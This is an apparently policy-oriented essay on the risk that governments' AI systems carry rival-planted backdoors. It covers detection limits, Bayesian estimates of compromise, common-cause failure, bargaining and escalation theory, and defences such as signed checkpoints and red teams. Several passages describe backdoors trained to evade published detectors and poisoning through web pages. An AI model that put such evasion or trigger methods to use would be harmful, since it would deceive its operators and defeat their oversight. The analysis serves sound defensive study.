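An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the attacker makes the key longer. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because with a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

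The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the training and that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. The second assumption is unproven, but the security of the internet depends on similar ones. If both hold, no efficient test can catch every possible backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite the work as evidence that weakening backdoors may be more practical than detecting them perfectly, and TrojAI put more effort into weakening them in its later years.

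But the theorem shows only that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable. Others can be found, including the 36 that Microsoft's scanner detected. The first result does not hide a backdoor from a customer who can read the weights, and the second does not cover large language models, in which training normally changes nearly all the weights. Other theorists have since extended the idea to language models, but only with further assumptions. Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web controls very little of the training, so the theorem does not show whether the resulting backdoor would be hard to find.

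### Researchers' backdoors and an adversary's

All these detection scores come from backdoors researchers planted, often with standard methods and in fairly small models. An intelligence service might plant one differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, so their detection rate may not apply to a backdoor planted in pre-training, like the one Hu and colleagues studied. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that their own backdoors may be easier to find than ones an adversary has hardened.

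An adversary can also read the research and test a model against the published detectors before releasing it. When Haselhorst's team trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid their detector, most versions worked much less often, but one still worked 48% of the time. In that version, the group that had revealed the backdoor fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that it is hard to evade detection without giving up the backdoor. That seems too strong, since a spy might be satisfied with a backdoor that worked half the time.

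A real backdoor could also be easier to find than the ones researchers plant. An attacker who poisons web pages cannot test the result on the finished model, and might leave more obvious traces than someone who can keep adjusting the weights.

Antivirus companies can test their products on viruses that criminals have released. There is no similar collection of AI backdoors from real attackers, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has planted one. A scanner that finds 88% of Microsoft's test backdoors might find nearly all of a rival state's or almost none.

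## How much should possible compromise lower confidence in one's own AI?

Possible compromise should usually lower confidence only slightly, but a doubt of a few per cent can reverse a decision when failure would be disastrous. The calculation is simple, but good figures for it are hard to find.

### The chance of compromise after a clean test

Suppose a government has 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are compromised. Its test catches half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. All these figures are invented. The test flags 50 compromised systems and 45 clean ones. The other 905 pass, and 50 of them (5.5%) are compromised.

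To do the same for a single system, let p be the chance of compromise before the test, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate. A system can pass because it is compromised and the test missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or because it is clean and the test did not flag it, which has probability (1−p)(1−f). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

chance of compromise after passing = p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

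With a better test that catches 90% of compromised systems, the 5.5% falls to 1.2%. With the original test but a prior chance of only 1%, it falls to 0.5%. A lower prior can therefore reduce the remaining chance of compromise more than a better test does.

The false-alarm rate hardly affects these results as long as it is low, but it matters a great deal when a system fails the test. In the first example, 45 of the 95 flagged systems are clean, so an alarm is right 53% of the time. If only 1% of systems were compromised, it would be right 9% of the time. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about software that detects break-ins. When attacks are very rare, most alarms are false, and the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct even if the detector is poor, because a system with a 1% risk would be clean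 about 99% of the time even if the test caught nothing.

### From a probability to a decision

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the government must choose between a military operation that relies on its AI and a negotiated settlement. The operation has a 95% chance of success if the AI is clean and 20% if it is compromised. Success is worth 100, failure −400 and the settlement 60.

If s is the chance of success, the operation is worth 100s − 400(1 − s) = 500s − 400 on average. That is more than 60 only if s is above 92%. If q is the chance that the AI is compromised, s is 0.95 − 0.75q.

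| Invented inputs (f = 5%) | Chance of compromise after passing | Chance of success | Average value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, d = 50% | 5.5% | 90.9% | 54 | Settle |
| p = 10%, d = 90% | 1.2% | 94.1% | 71 | Act |
| p = 1%, d = 50% | 0.5% | 94.6% | 73 | Act |

A government that ignored the possibility of compromise would act in all three cases. Allowing for it changes only the first.

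The government should act only if the chance that its AI is compromised is below 4%. If the AI is clean, acting is worth 75 on average, which is 15 more than settling. If it is compromised, acting is worth −300, which is 360 less than settling. That loss is 24 times the gain, so acting is the better choice only if the AI is more than 24 times as likely to be clean as compromised.

The result also depends on how reliably the rival's backdoor works. If it activated only half the time, a compromised system would succeed 57.5% of the time instead of 20%. The chance of success in the first case would then be 92.9%, and acting would be the better choice.

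The government may also have used AI to estimate the 95%. If it used the AI under suspicion, the estimate is suspect too, and the formula does not account for this. CSET describes a similar dilemma in military planning, where commanders use AI to reduce uncertainty, but relying on AI adds a new source of it.

### Testing twice

In the first case, a second test might lower the chance of compromise enough to act. If it also detects half of compromised systems, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first test, only a quarter of compromised systems will pass both. A system that passes both then has a 3.0% chance of being compromised.

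But some backdoors are harder to find than others. Suppose each test misses 10% of the easy kind and 90% of the hard kind, and the two kinds are equally common. Each test still misses half of all backdoors. But both tests miss 1% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, so 41% of all backdoors pass both tests, not 25%. The chance of compromise after two passes is then 4.8%, and the government should still settle.

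*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an AI that writes code and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets through is the product of their two failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same things. In the example of the two tests, the product is 25% and the covariance adds 16 percentage points. A government that multiplied the rates and ignored this overlap would overestimate its safety.

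### Why a good track record hardly helps

Years of working well, which officials may cite in a system's favour, are weaker evidence than they seem, even for accidental faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

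A record of success on routine tasks should not change a government's estimate of the chance that its AI has a dormant backdoor. A success is evidence against compromise only if a clean system would be more likely to succeed at the task than a compromised one. A dormant backdoor does not affect routine work, so both systems would succeed equally often, and more successes would not make the evidence any stronger.

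If the trigger can appear by accident, a record of successful tasks slightly lowers the estimated chance of compromise. Suppose the trigger appears in one task in a billion and the system completes a million tasks without trouble. The chance of compromise in the first case then falls from 5.525% to 5.520%. By contrast, the same record would practically rule out an ordinary fault that appeared once in every thousand tasks.

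A rival may also save a backdoor for a major war if it expects to get only one use before the other side replaces the system. The system's success in a border clash would then be weak evidence that it would work in that war. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even without an enemy, a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another.

Further success can sometimes reduce the confidence an assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars, where successes can come in runs because conditions stay the same. A thousand successes in a row may then be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. If assessors begin with too little confidence and make the most cautious assumptions their evidence allows, a long run without failures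 eventually lowers their confidence in the system.

Experience with a system is more useful for detecting faults that affect everyday work, such as a steady political slant. Realistic exercises could also expose a backdoor triggered by a normal feature of war, such as the sight of enemy vehicles, but are unlikely to expose one triggered by a signal that only the rival knows.

### When several systems fail together

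Suppose a government keeps three AI systems so that it has spares if one fails, and each has a 5.5% chance of compromise after testing. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.055 cubed, or about 0.02%. If all three run on the same model and any backdoor would be in that model, the chance is still 5.5%, roughly 300 times as high. This is a common-cause failure, and adding a fourth system that used the same model would not lower that chance.

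This matters even if the systems are not identical. If there were a 1% chance that all three contained the same poisoned component, the chance of losing all three would be at least 1%, about 60 times the chance for independent systems.

Separate models are not always safer, though. The chance that at least one of three independent systems is compromised is 16%, compared with 5.5% if they share a model. If an operation needs all three, for example one to find targets, another to plan routes and a third to pass on orders, separate models make it more likely that the operation is compromised. Separate models help when one system can replace another, or when the government can follow the majority, since the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is 0.9%.

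Buying from several companies does not guarantee independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people working separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, but used AI agents running models from several companies instead of people. The 48 programs that passed an initial check were then run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake.

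Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote a program like that. Voting did not help when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Other studies have found shared errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same company and among larger models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Some correlation is to be expected, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity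 of Monoculture* (2026) found that the apparent excess agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst counts as independent.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and two models can make the same mistakes without sharing a backdoor. For a government worried about sabotage, shared weights, training data or software matter more than shared mistakes. Ghanem notes that two formally separate organisations can still license the same model or train on the same public data.

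### Where the figures could come from

History does not provide a value for p, because nobody knows what share of past operations remains secret. Banerjee and Aarne rank the likely attackers in words and give no probabilities. A supplier's record is hard to use because the government usually knows only that nobody has found a backdoor in the supplier's past models, not that the models were clean. If it knew they were all clean, it could apply Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone who starts with no other information: after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). A supplier known to have delivered 98 clean models out of 98 would then have a 99% chance of delivering another.

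It may be easier to estimate p in parts. Officials might give a 50% chance that a rival tries to compromise the system, a 40% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 50% chance that the resulting backdoor would survive later training. Multiplying these gives 10%. The figures are still guesses, but counter-intelligence staff can argue about the first, security staff about the second and AI researchers about the third.

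Small doubts about many parts add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a short, seven-part argument that a model could not help hackers much. Being 95% confident in the whole argument required being 99.3% confident in each part. If a system has seven components that are each 99% likely to be clean, and their risks are independent, the whole system is only 93% likely to be clean. Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts who would normally supply such estimates. A government should be wary of doing that when assessing possible compromise, since the models could be compromised themselves.

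Researchers measure the detection rate, d, on backdoors they planted themselves, and a rival's may be easier or harder to find. If a government thinks a detection rate of 10% is as likely as one of 90%, it can use the average, 50%, for a single test. But it should not treat a second test as independent, because a backdoor that is hard for one test to find may be hard for the other too.

A measured false-alarm rate may not carry over to other models either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector whose published rate came entirely from models trained in one way. When the researchers included clean models trained with smaller adjustments at each step, the detector wrongly flagged two of six. A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. A government that believed the rate was 5% when it was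 really one in three would think an alarm in the first example had a 53% chance of being right, but the true chance would be 14%.

### When nobody knows p or d

A government can still ask which values would change its decision. The table gives the chance of compromise after a clean test for a range of invented inputs, all with a 5% false-alarm rate. In the military example, the government should act if the result is below 4%.

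| Prior chance of compromise (p) | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 18.4% | 4.3% |

If officials agree that p is about 1%, they can act without settling their disagreement about the test. If they think p is 30%, none of these tests is good enough. The quality of the test affects the decision only in the middle row, where they can act only if d is at least 64%. Officials who accept that d is 50% need only decide whether p is above or below about 7%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

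A government that has no evidence and assumes the worst must set p at 100% and never use any AI, so assuming the worst is not a neutral response to ignorance. Salako and Zhao's cautious method avoids this by taking the most pessimistic view that fits what the assessor can justify, so the assessor must start with some justified confidence. Excessive caution also leaves a government worse off when its AI is clean. In the military example, a government that settles in that case gives up 15 points on average.

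### Are invented numbers worse than none?

One objection is that a formula makes guesses look like measurements. An official who reads "5.5%" may forget that it rests on a guess of 10%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers they respect reject probabilities for design faults, partly because such figures tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about whether a system is safe enough are already disagreeing about probabilities. They also think it is useful to know when the calculation shows little reason for confidence.

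There is some evidence that expressing probabilities as numbers improves judgement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that they consistently became less accurate when the numbers were replaced with broad categories like those intelligence analysts use, such as "likely". This supports using numbers in general, but it is weaker support for using them to estimate the chance of a hidden backdoor. Researchers could check those forecasts against events, whereas a government may never learn whether its model was compromised, so its experts get little chance to improve their estimates.

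The objection is strongest when the answer is close to the threshold. In the first case, the decision to start a military operation depends on the difference between 5.5% and 4%, yet the estimate of p could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Halving p to 5% would reduce the chance of compromise after passing to 2.7%, making it better to act. The government should then conclude that these figures are too uncertain to settle the decision. Reporting the chance of compromise as a range of 3% to 12%, for values of p from 5% to 20%, would make that clear.

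### When the discount is negligible

The possibility of compromise matters little when the decision is not close. If the settlement in the example were worth nothing, the government would need only an 80% chance of success to act, and it could accept a 20% chance of compromise. In the third case, the possibility of compromise lowers the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, which is probably less than the error in the original estimate of 95%.

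Possible compromise also matters little when a compromised system can do only slight harm. If compromise would reduce the chance of success from 95% to 94%, even a 50% chance of compromise should lower confidence in success by only half a percentage point. Such tasks include drafting a routine letter that somebody reads before sending, doing a calculation that staff can check by other means, and making a choice that staff can reverse the next day.

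Small risks can still add up. An office that could manage without its AI for a week may be right to ignore the risk, but offices that share a model could all lose it in the same week.

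## Does this doubt give a powerful state reason to hold back or bargain?

Doubt about its own AI systems can give a powerful state reason to hold back or bargain, but a small doubt is usually enough only when failure would be catastrophic and the state has time to choose. Otherwise the doubt may change nothing, and a state that discovers during a crisis that its systems have been compromised may attack sooner.

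### The argument for bargaining

Suppose a state believes its AI gives it a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. It may see no strategic need to bargain with weaker parties, because it expects to get what it wants without their agreement. The argument that it should think again runs as follows:

1. The advantage depends on the AI working when the state uses it against a rival.
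2. A hidden backdoor could make the AI fail, or help the rival, at that moment.
3. No existing test can rule this out.
4. Trying to impose its will is therefore more of a gamble than the state thought, and worth less.
5. A settlement that does not rely on the AI keeps its value, so it becomes more attractive by comparison.

These steps show that the gap between the two options narrows, but not that the settlement becomes the better one. In the earlier military example, a 4% chance of compromise was enough to change the decision, partly because the settlement was not much worse than the operation to begin with.

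A settlement would also lose value if the state used the same AI to check whether its rival was keeping the agreement, because a backdoor could hide violations.

### Other reasons to doubt an AI advantage

Even a state that could prove its AI had not been compromised would have reasons to doubt that it would win an AI arms race. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, gives several in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Progress in AI keeps surprising experts, and using AI to speed up research makes sudden jumps more likely. States also don't know what their rivals have built in secret or stolen, and Drexler cites the Volt Typhoon intrusions as an example. New weapons often perform unpredictably in war, as tanks did in the First World War and small drones have in recent conflicts. Drexler concludes that nobody today can justifiably be confident of winning.

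People close to the decisions seem unsure as well. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and none was confident they could predict how AI would affect relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

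A state unsure of winning might simply spend more on the race. Drexler answers that some kinds of cooperation, such as joint work on ways to verify agreements, require states to give up little and can begin while they are still competing. That is plausible for research, but a state would give up much more by agreeing not to use a system it had already built.

Drexler also accepts that one side's lead could eventually become so large that everyone could see who would win. He thinks this would be dangerous, because a state that expected to lose everything might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ocean to destroy the electronics in its rival's data centres. A leading state would then have a reason to reassure its rivals even if it had no doubts about its own AI.

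### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War is expensive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they sometimes don't. In his example, two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

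More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be A's and B's costs of fighting, as shares of the prize. Fighting is worth p − a to A, so A should accept any larger share. State B should accept any split that gives A less than p + b. As long as fighting costs something, some splits satisfy both.

This is true even for a very powerful state. If p is 95% and fighting costs each side $20, A should prefer any settlement worth more than $75 to a war. A state that is sure of its AI therefore still has a reason to bargain, though on terms that heavily favor it. That reason would be weaker if AI reduced the cost of fighting. Some of the experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that AI could lower the political costs of war.

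The bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must arise because one side knows something the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each also has reasons to exaggerate its strength or to hide an advantage that the other could counter.

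Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904, before the war that Russia lost. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria despite repeated Japanese offers. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

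### How much doubt would change a powerful state's demands

A rival that has planted a backdoor knows it is there, but the powerful state does not. A variation on Fearon's example, with invented figures, shows how this affects bargaining.

The powerful state takes a share of the $100, and the rival either accepts this or fights. Fighting costs each side $20. The powerful state would win 95% of the time with clean AI but only 20% with compromised AI. A rival without a backdoor would lose $15 on average by fighting, so it would let the powerful state take everything. A rival with a backdoor would gain $60 on average by fighting, so it would accept only if the powerful state took $40 or less.

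The powerful state does not know which rival it faces. If it takes everything, it gets $100 when its AI is clean and nothing, on average, when its AI is compromised. If it takes $40, it gets $40 either way. Taking everything is better unless the chance of compromise is above 60%. A state that put the chance at 5% would take everything, and would end up at war only if its AI was compromised.

The threshold is much lower if a failed war would cost more than the prize.

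| Powerful state's average result from fighting with compromised AI | Chance of compromise above which it should take only $40 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 60% |
| −$200 | 20% |
| −$500 | 10% |
| −$1,100 | 5% |

A 5% doubt is enough reason to hold back or bargain only if the state stands to lose at least 11 times the value of what is in dispute. A war that led to nuclear retaliation could easily cause a loss that large, but a failed attempt to win a trade dispute would not.

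In a real crisis, the powerful state might treat a surprisingly firm refusal as a warning and reconsider. But if that worked, a rival without a backdoor could refuse just as firmly.

### Why a secret compromise is different from a visible weapon

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines a closely related problem, the hacking of systems that detect nuclear attacks and pass on launch orders. A state can reveal its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, because the enemy cannot stop all of them. This helps both sides agree on what a war would do to them, and so avoid one.

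An attacker that describes its access to a system in enough detail to be believed also tells the target what to fix. Stuxnet took years to develop, but software companies closed the holes it used within weeks of its discovery. The attacker therefore keeps its access secret. It sees no need to back down because it knows that the target's weapons may not work, while the target, unaware of this, takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

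Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether there is a compromise and what the target finds.

| What the target finds | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each side deters the other | High risk of war |
| A compromise that it cannot fix in time | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike first | The rival can demand concessions, or the target may strike first |
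| A compromise that it believes it has fixed | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The most dangerous outcome is that the target doesn't know anything is wrong. Gartzke and Lindsay think that a general fear of compromise may make states more careful, which supports the argument for restraint. But they also expect states with compromised systems to underestimate the problem, so the states that most need the doubt may have too little of it.

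There is some reason to apply this to AI. An Atlantic Council report argues that the vulnerabilities of military AI are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, though the consequences could be greater once armed forces depend on it. One difference is that an owner who learns of an AI backdoor may still be unable to remove it, so a rival could reveal the backdoor and keep some leverage. But the owner could stop using the model, and the rival would lose the chance to surprise the owner in battle. A rival that wanted to prevent a war might accept that loss, while one that expected a war would probably stay silent.

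The powerful state may also be an unlikely victim. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the strongest states to be the hardest to compromise and the best at detecting a compromise. They consider a crisis between a strong and a weak state the most dangerous kind, because the strong state has probably hacked the weak one. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that gaining remote access to nuclear command systems is difficult. A weak state might reach AI more easily, through poisoned web pages, though the result would be unreliable.

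### When doubt could lead to an attack

CSET warns that discovering a compromise could push leaders to escalate deliberately if war already seemed close. They might no longer know which of their important systems would work or survive an attack. If they expected war anyway, they might prefer to fight before the rival could disable anything else.

A state that has always assumed a 5% chance that its AI is compromised can plan for it by keeping older systems ready or avoiding commitments that depend on the AI. But if it finds a backdoor during a crisis, it has to decide quickly how to respond, with evidence of hostile intent and no way of knowing what else the rival has done.

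But a discovery could also make a state more cautious. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a target may feel it must use its weapons before it loses them, but they think learning of a weakness could also plausibly persuade it to compromise. The available research does not settle which is more likely. The sequence of events CSET describes is hypothetical. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* notes that research on hacking and nuclear weapons has not yet established which routes from the technology to instability are the most likely. Schneider (2026) still treats it as an open question whether uncertainty about the effects of cyber operations makes war less likely.

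CSET recommends that states hold back from operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. Such restraint is one of the more realistic subjects for a bargain, because both sides would benefit from it in a crisis. But a bargain would be hard to enforce, because neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying.

### When the rival has doubts too

The rival's AI may also be compromised, perhaps by the powerful state. If both sides' AI might fail, the outcome of a war could depend on ships, aircraft and missiles. A state that leads only in AI would then have good reason to be cautious, but one that also has much stronger conventional forces might not.

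Secret attacks by both sides could make agreement harder. Suppose each state has planted a backdoor in the other's AI, does not suspect the one in its own, and puts its chance of winning at 80%. In the version of the $100 example with equal costs, each would expect to gain $60 by fighting and would refuse any smaller share, so together they would want $120 when only $100 is available. Both would be more willing to settle if they considered that the other might have planted a backdoor too. The argument for bargaining relies on this kind of doubt.

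### Rumours and bluffs

A rival that has no backdoor into the powerful state's AI systems would still like the state to believe otherwise. It could hint at a backdoor in public, or plant misleading evidence for investigators to find. If the state reduced its demands whenever a rival did this, all its rivals would have reason to do the same.

Fearon shows that the other side learns nothing from a statement of this kind if a state gives up nothing by making it, because a weak state has as much reason to make it as a strong one. The powerful state should therefore give a bare claim little weight and base its doubts on its own tests and what it knows about its suppliers.

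Ignoring every warning is also risky, because some are true. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Germany's state secretary for foreign affairs had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Such warnings had little effect on German leaders, and Germany and Russia were at war within two weeks.

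States can make a warning more believable by taking on a burden that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. A rival with a backdoor could do this without saying why it was confident. But mobilising troops also makes war more likely.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back gives a powerful state time to test its AI but also lets its rival catch up. If the state expects to lose its lead within a year, it may decide that a 5% chance of compromise is a smaller risk than waiting. A clean test result may also become unreliable sooner than the state expects, since the rival could compromise the AI after the test.

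Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, which arises when a state would later have reason to break a promise. For example, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems, even more than private information, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

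A bargain based on doubt has the same problem. Suppose a powerful state agrees to share power because it doesn't fully trust its AI. If a better test later convinces the state that its AI hasn't been compromised, the state may no longer want to keep the agreement. Weaker parties will foresee this, and would be wise to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as money, territory or a share of control over the AI itself, instead of promises.

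How quickly AI improves also matters. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits come gradually, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. But if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, that state may think an attack is its last chance. They argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. Doubt about the leader's AI could have the same effect if the weaker state shares it, because the leader's advantage would seem less threatening.

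### Threatening sabotage openly

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent any state from gaining a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a strong reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because they would be at the state's mercy if it controlled the system and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are so hard to protect that a state should expect its project to fail, and that this is already the situation between the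 leading powers. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections of one another's projects.

MAIM is supposed to restrain a state by stopping it from building the dominant AI, whereas hidden compromise would make the AI fail after the state had built it. A state whose training keeps going wrong can see that it does not have the AI it wanted, but a state with a backdoored model may see excellent test results and become bolder.

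Covert sabotage has a weakness as a deterrent, because deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat. As Gartzke and Lindsay put it, "Secret capabilities cannot deter." Hendrycks and colleagues agree that each side must know that the other is ready to act, but they also recommend improving cyberattacks, some of which leave few signs. These positions are partly compatible, since a state can announce that it will sabotage dangerous projects without revealing how. But the announcement has to be believable, and if nobody ever notices any sabotage, the threatened state may conclude that there is none.

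Knowing when to act is a further problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a rival may not see how close a project is to success. Counting chips and data centres would miss an advance in methods, such as the one behind DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025. A state could also mistake a large commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it without cause. If progress came very fast, a worried government might have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking on weak evidence.

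A policy of routine sabotage would also give every state more reason to suspect its own AI. That suspicion might encourage restraint in peacetime, but each discovery of sabotage could set off the escalation that CSET describes.

### What the doubt is likely to do

| Situation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Failure would be catastrophic, the state can afford to wait, and a tolerable settlement does not rely on its AI | Restraint |
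| The state finds a compromise that it cannot fix quickly, and expects a war soon | Pre-emption |
| The state thinks its AI works now but that a rival will probably compromise it later | Pre-emption |
| The chance of compromise is small compared with the loss from settling | Neither |
| The state would probably win without its AI | Neither |
| The only evidence is the rival's own unsupported claim | Neither |

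Nuclear weapons could push a state toward restraint, because a failed attempt at dominance could be catastrophic, but a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might act early. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. On that view, doubts about AI are safer when they do not extend to the nuclear force.

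The doubt will also affect leaders only if they take it seriously. Horowitz notes that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and may trust it too little after it has improved. A government could therefore be most confident in its AI when it understands it least. Horowitz also says it is too early to have evidence on how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, so these judgements rest mainly on theory and experience with other technologies.

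This doubt gives a powerful state a reason to bargain mainly with those who might have compromised its AI, or who could hurt the state badly if the AI failed. It gives much less reason to include future generations or a small country that could do neither. The moral case for including them is that they will have to live with the result, which would be just as true if the state could prove its AI was uncompromised.

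## What can a state do to earn justified confidence?

A state can make its AI harder to compromise and limit the damage if an attack succeeds, but no combination of defences can prove that a model is clean. Most of the defences below make compromise less likely in the first place, which can raise confidence more than a better test would. Each defence covers only some of the routes an attacker might take.

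| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of data origin | Swapping data after collection | Data that was already poisoned | Giving up data of unknown origin |
| Signed weights and checkpoints | Replacing a finished or half-trained model | Poison that went in before the signature | Guarding keys and signing again after each legitimate change |
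| Protected training systems | Break-ins and unauthorised edits | Poisoned public data | Slower research, expensive data centres |
| Insider-threat programmes | Tampering by recruited staff | Executives who control the programme | Slow vetting and fewer candidates |
| Independent red teams | Overlooking weaknesses in the other defences | Methods the testers did not try | Fees, and outsiders who know the weak points |
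| Separate suppliers | Disabling every system with one backdoor | Origins that the suppliers share | Several contracts and evaluations |

### Data records and signatures

A data record gives each document's source, collection date and hash. These records take up little storage. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the study by Souly and colleagues would contain about 260 million of them, and their hashes, at a typical 32 bytes each, would fit in about 8 gigabytes. The bigger drawback is that a strict developer has to discard text whose origin nobody can establish, which would do the most harm in languages with little text.

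An accurate record does not make a document safe. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* cites evidence that Russian-run websites publish propaganda specifically to influence AI training. A developer could correctly record the address of one of those pages and still train on it. Records are more useful once someone has identified a hostile site, because the developer can look up which models trained on it instead of having to suspect all of them.

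Signing each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, makes a later swap detectable unless the attacker has also stolen the signing key. An auditor with the training data and two consecutive checkpoints could also repeat the training between them. If the result differed markedly from the second checkpoint, someone might have edited the weights by hand. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the auditor would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Repeating 1% of the training would take about 1% of the original computing power. This check would not detect poison in the recorded data, because the repeated training would use the same data.

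### Protecting the training systems

Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict controls on access to training systems, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to catch insiders. They argue that market pressure keeps AI services running, since outages cost a company money and customers, but has not produced a similar effort to protect integrity.

One basic precaution is to prevent anyone from changing training data or weights alone. If one engineer in 200 secretly works for a rival, and two engineers chosen at random must approve each change, the chance that both work for the rival is about one in 40,000. The actual protection is weaker because an intelligence service would try to recruit the two people it needed. But it would have to approach both, and either might report the attempt.

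These measures can slow a company down. Engineers have to wait for approval, and thorough background checks can take months and rule out many foreign researchers. The measures also do nothing about poisoned web pages, which the company's own staff may collect in good faith.

### Independent red teams

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does. It could break into a company's training systems or plant a harmless backdoor to test whether the company's checks detect it.

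Deliberately planting backdoors would let a government estimate how often the checks on its own systems catch them, a figure it badly lacks. The estimate would be rough. If a red team planted 20 backdoors and the company caught 18, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. A rival's backdoors might also be harder to find than the red team's. But a bad result would still be informative, because a company that misses simple backdoors has little chance of finding carefully hidden ones.

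The red team itself becomes a risk, because its members learn exactly where the defences are weak. The government has to vet them as carefully as the developer's own staff.

### Separate suppliers

Using several suppliers protects a government from common-cause failure only if their models have separate origins. Two companies may sell models built on the same open weights, as some of Nvidia's are built on Qwen. A government therefore has to ask each supplier which weights it started from, whose answers it trained on, and which software and data centres it uses. It has to ask again after each update.

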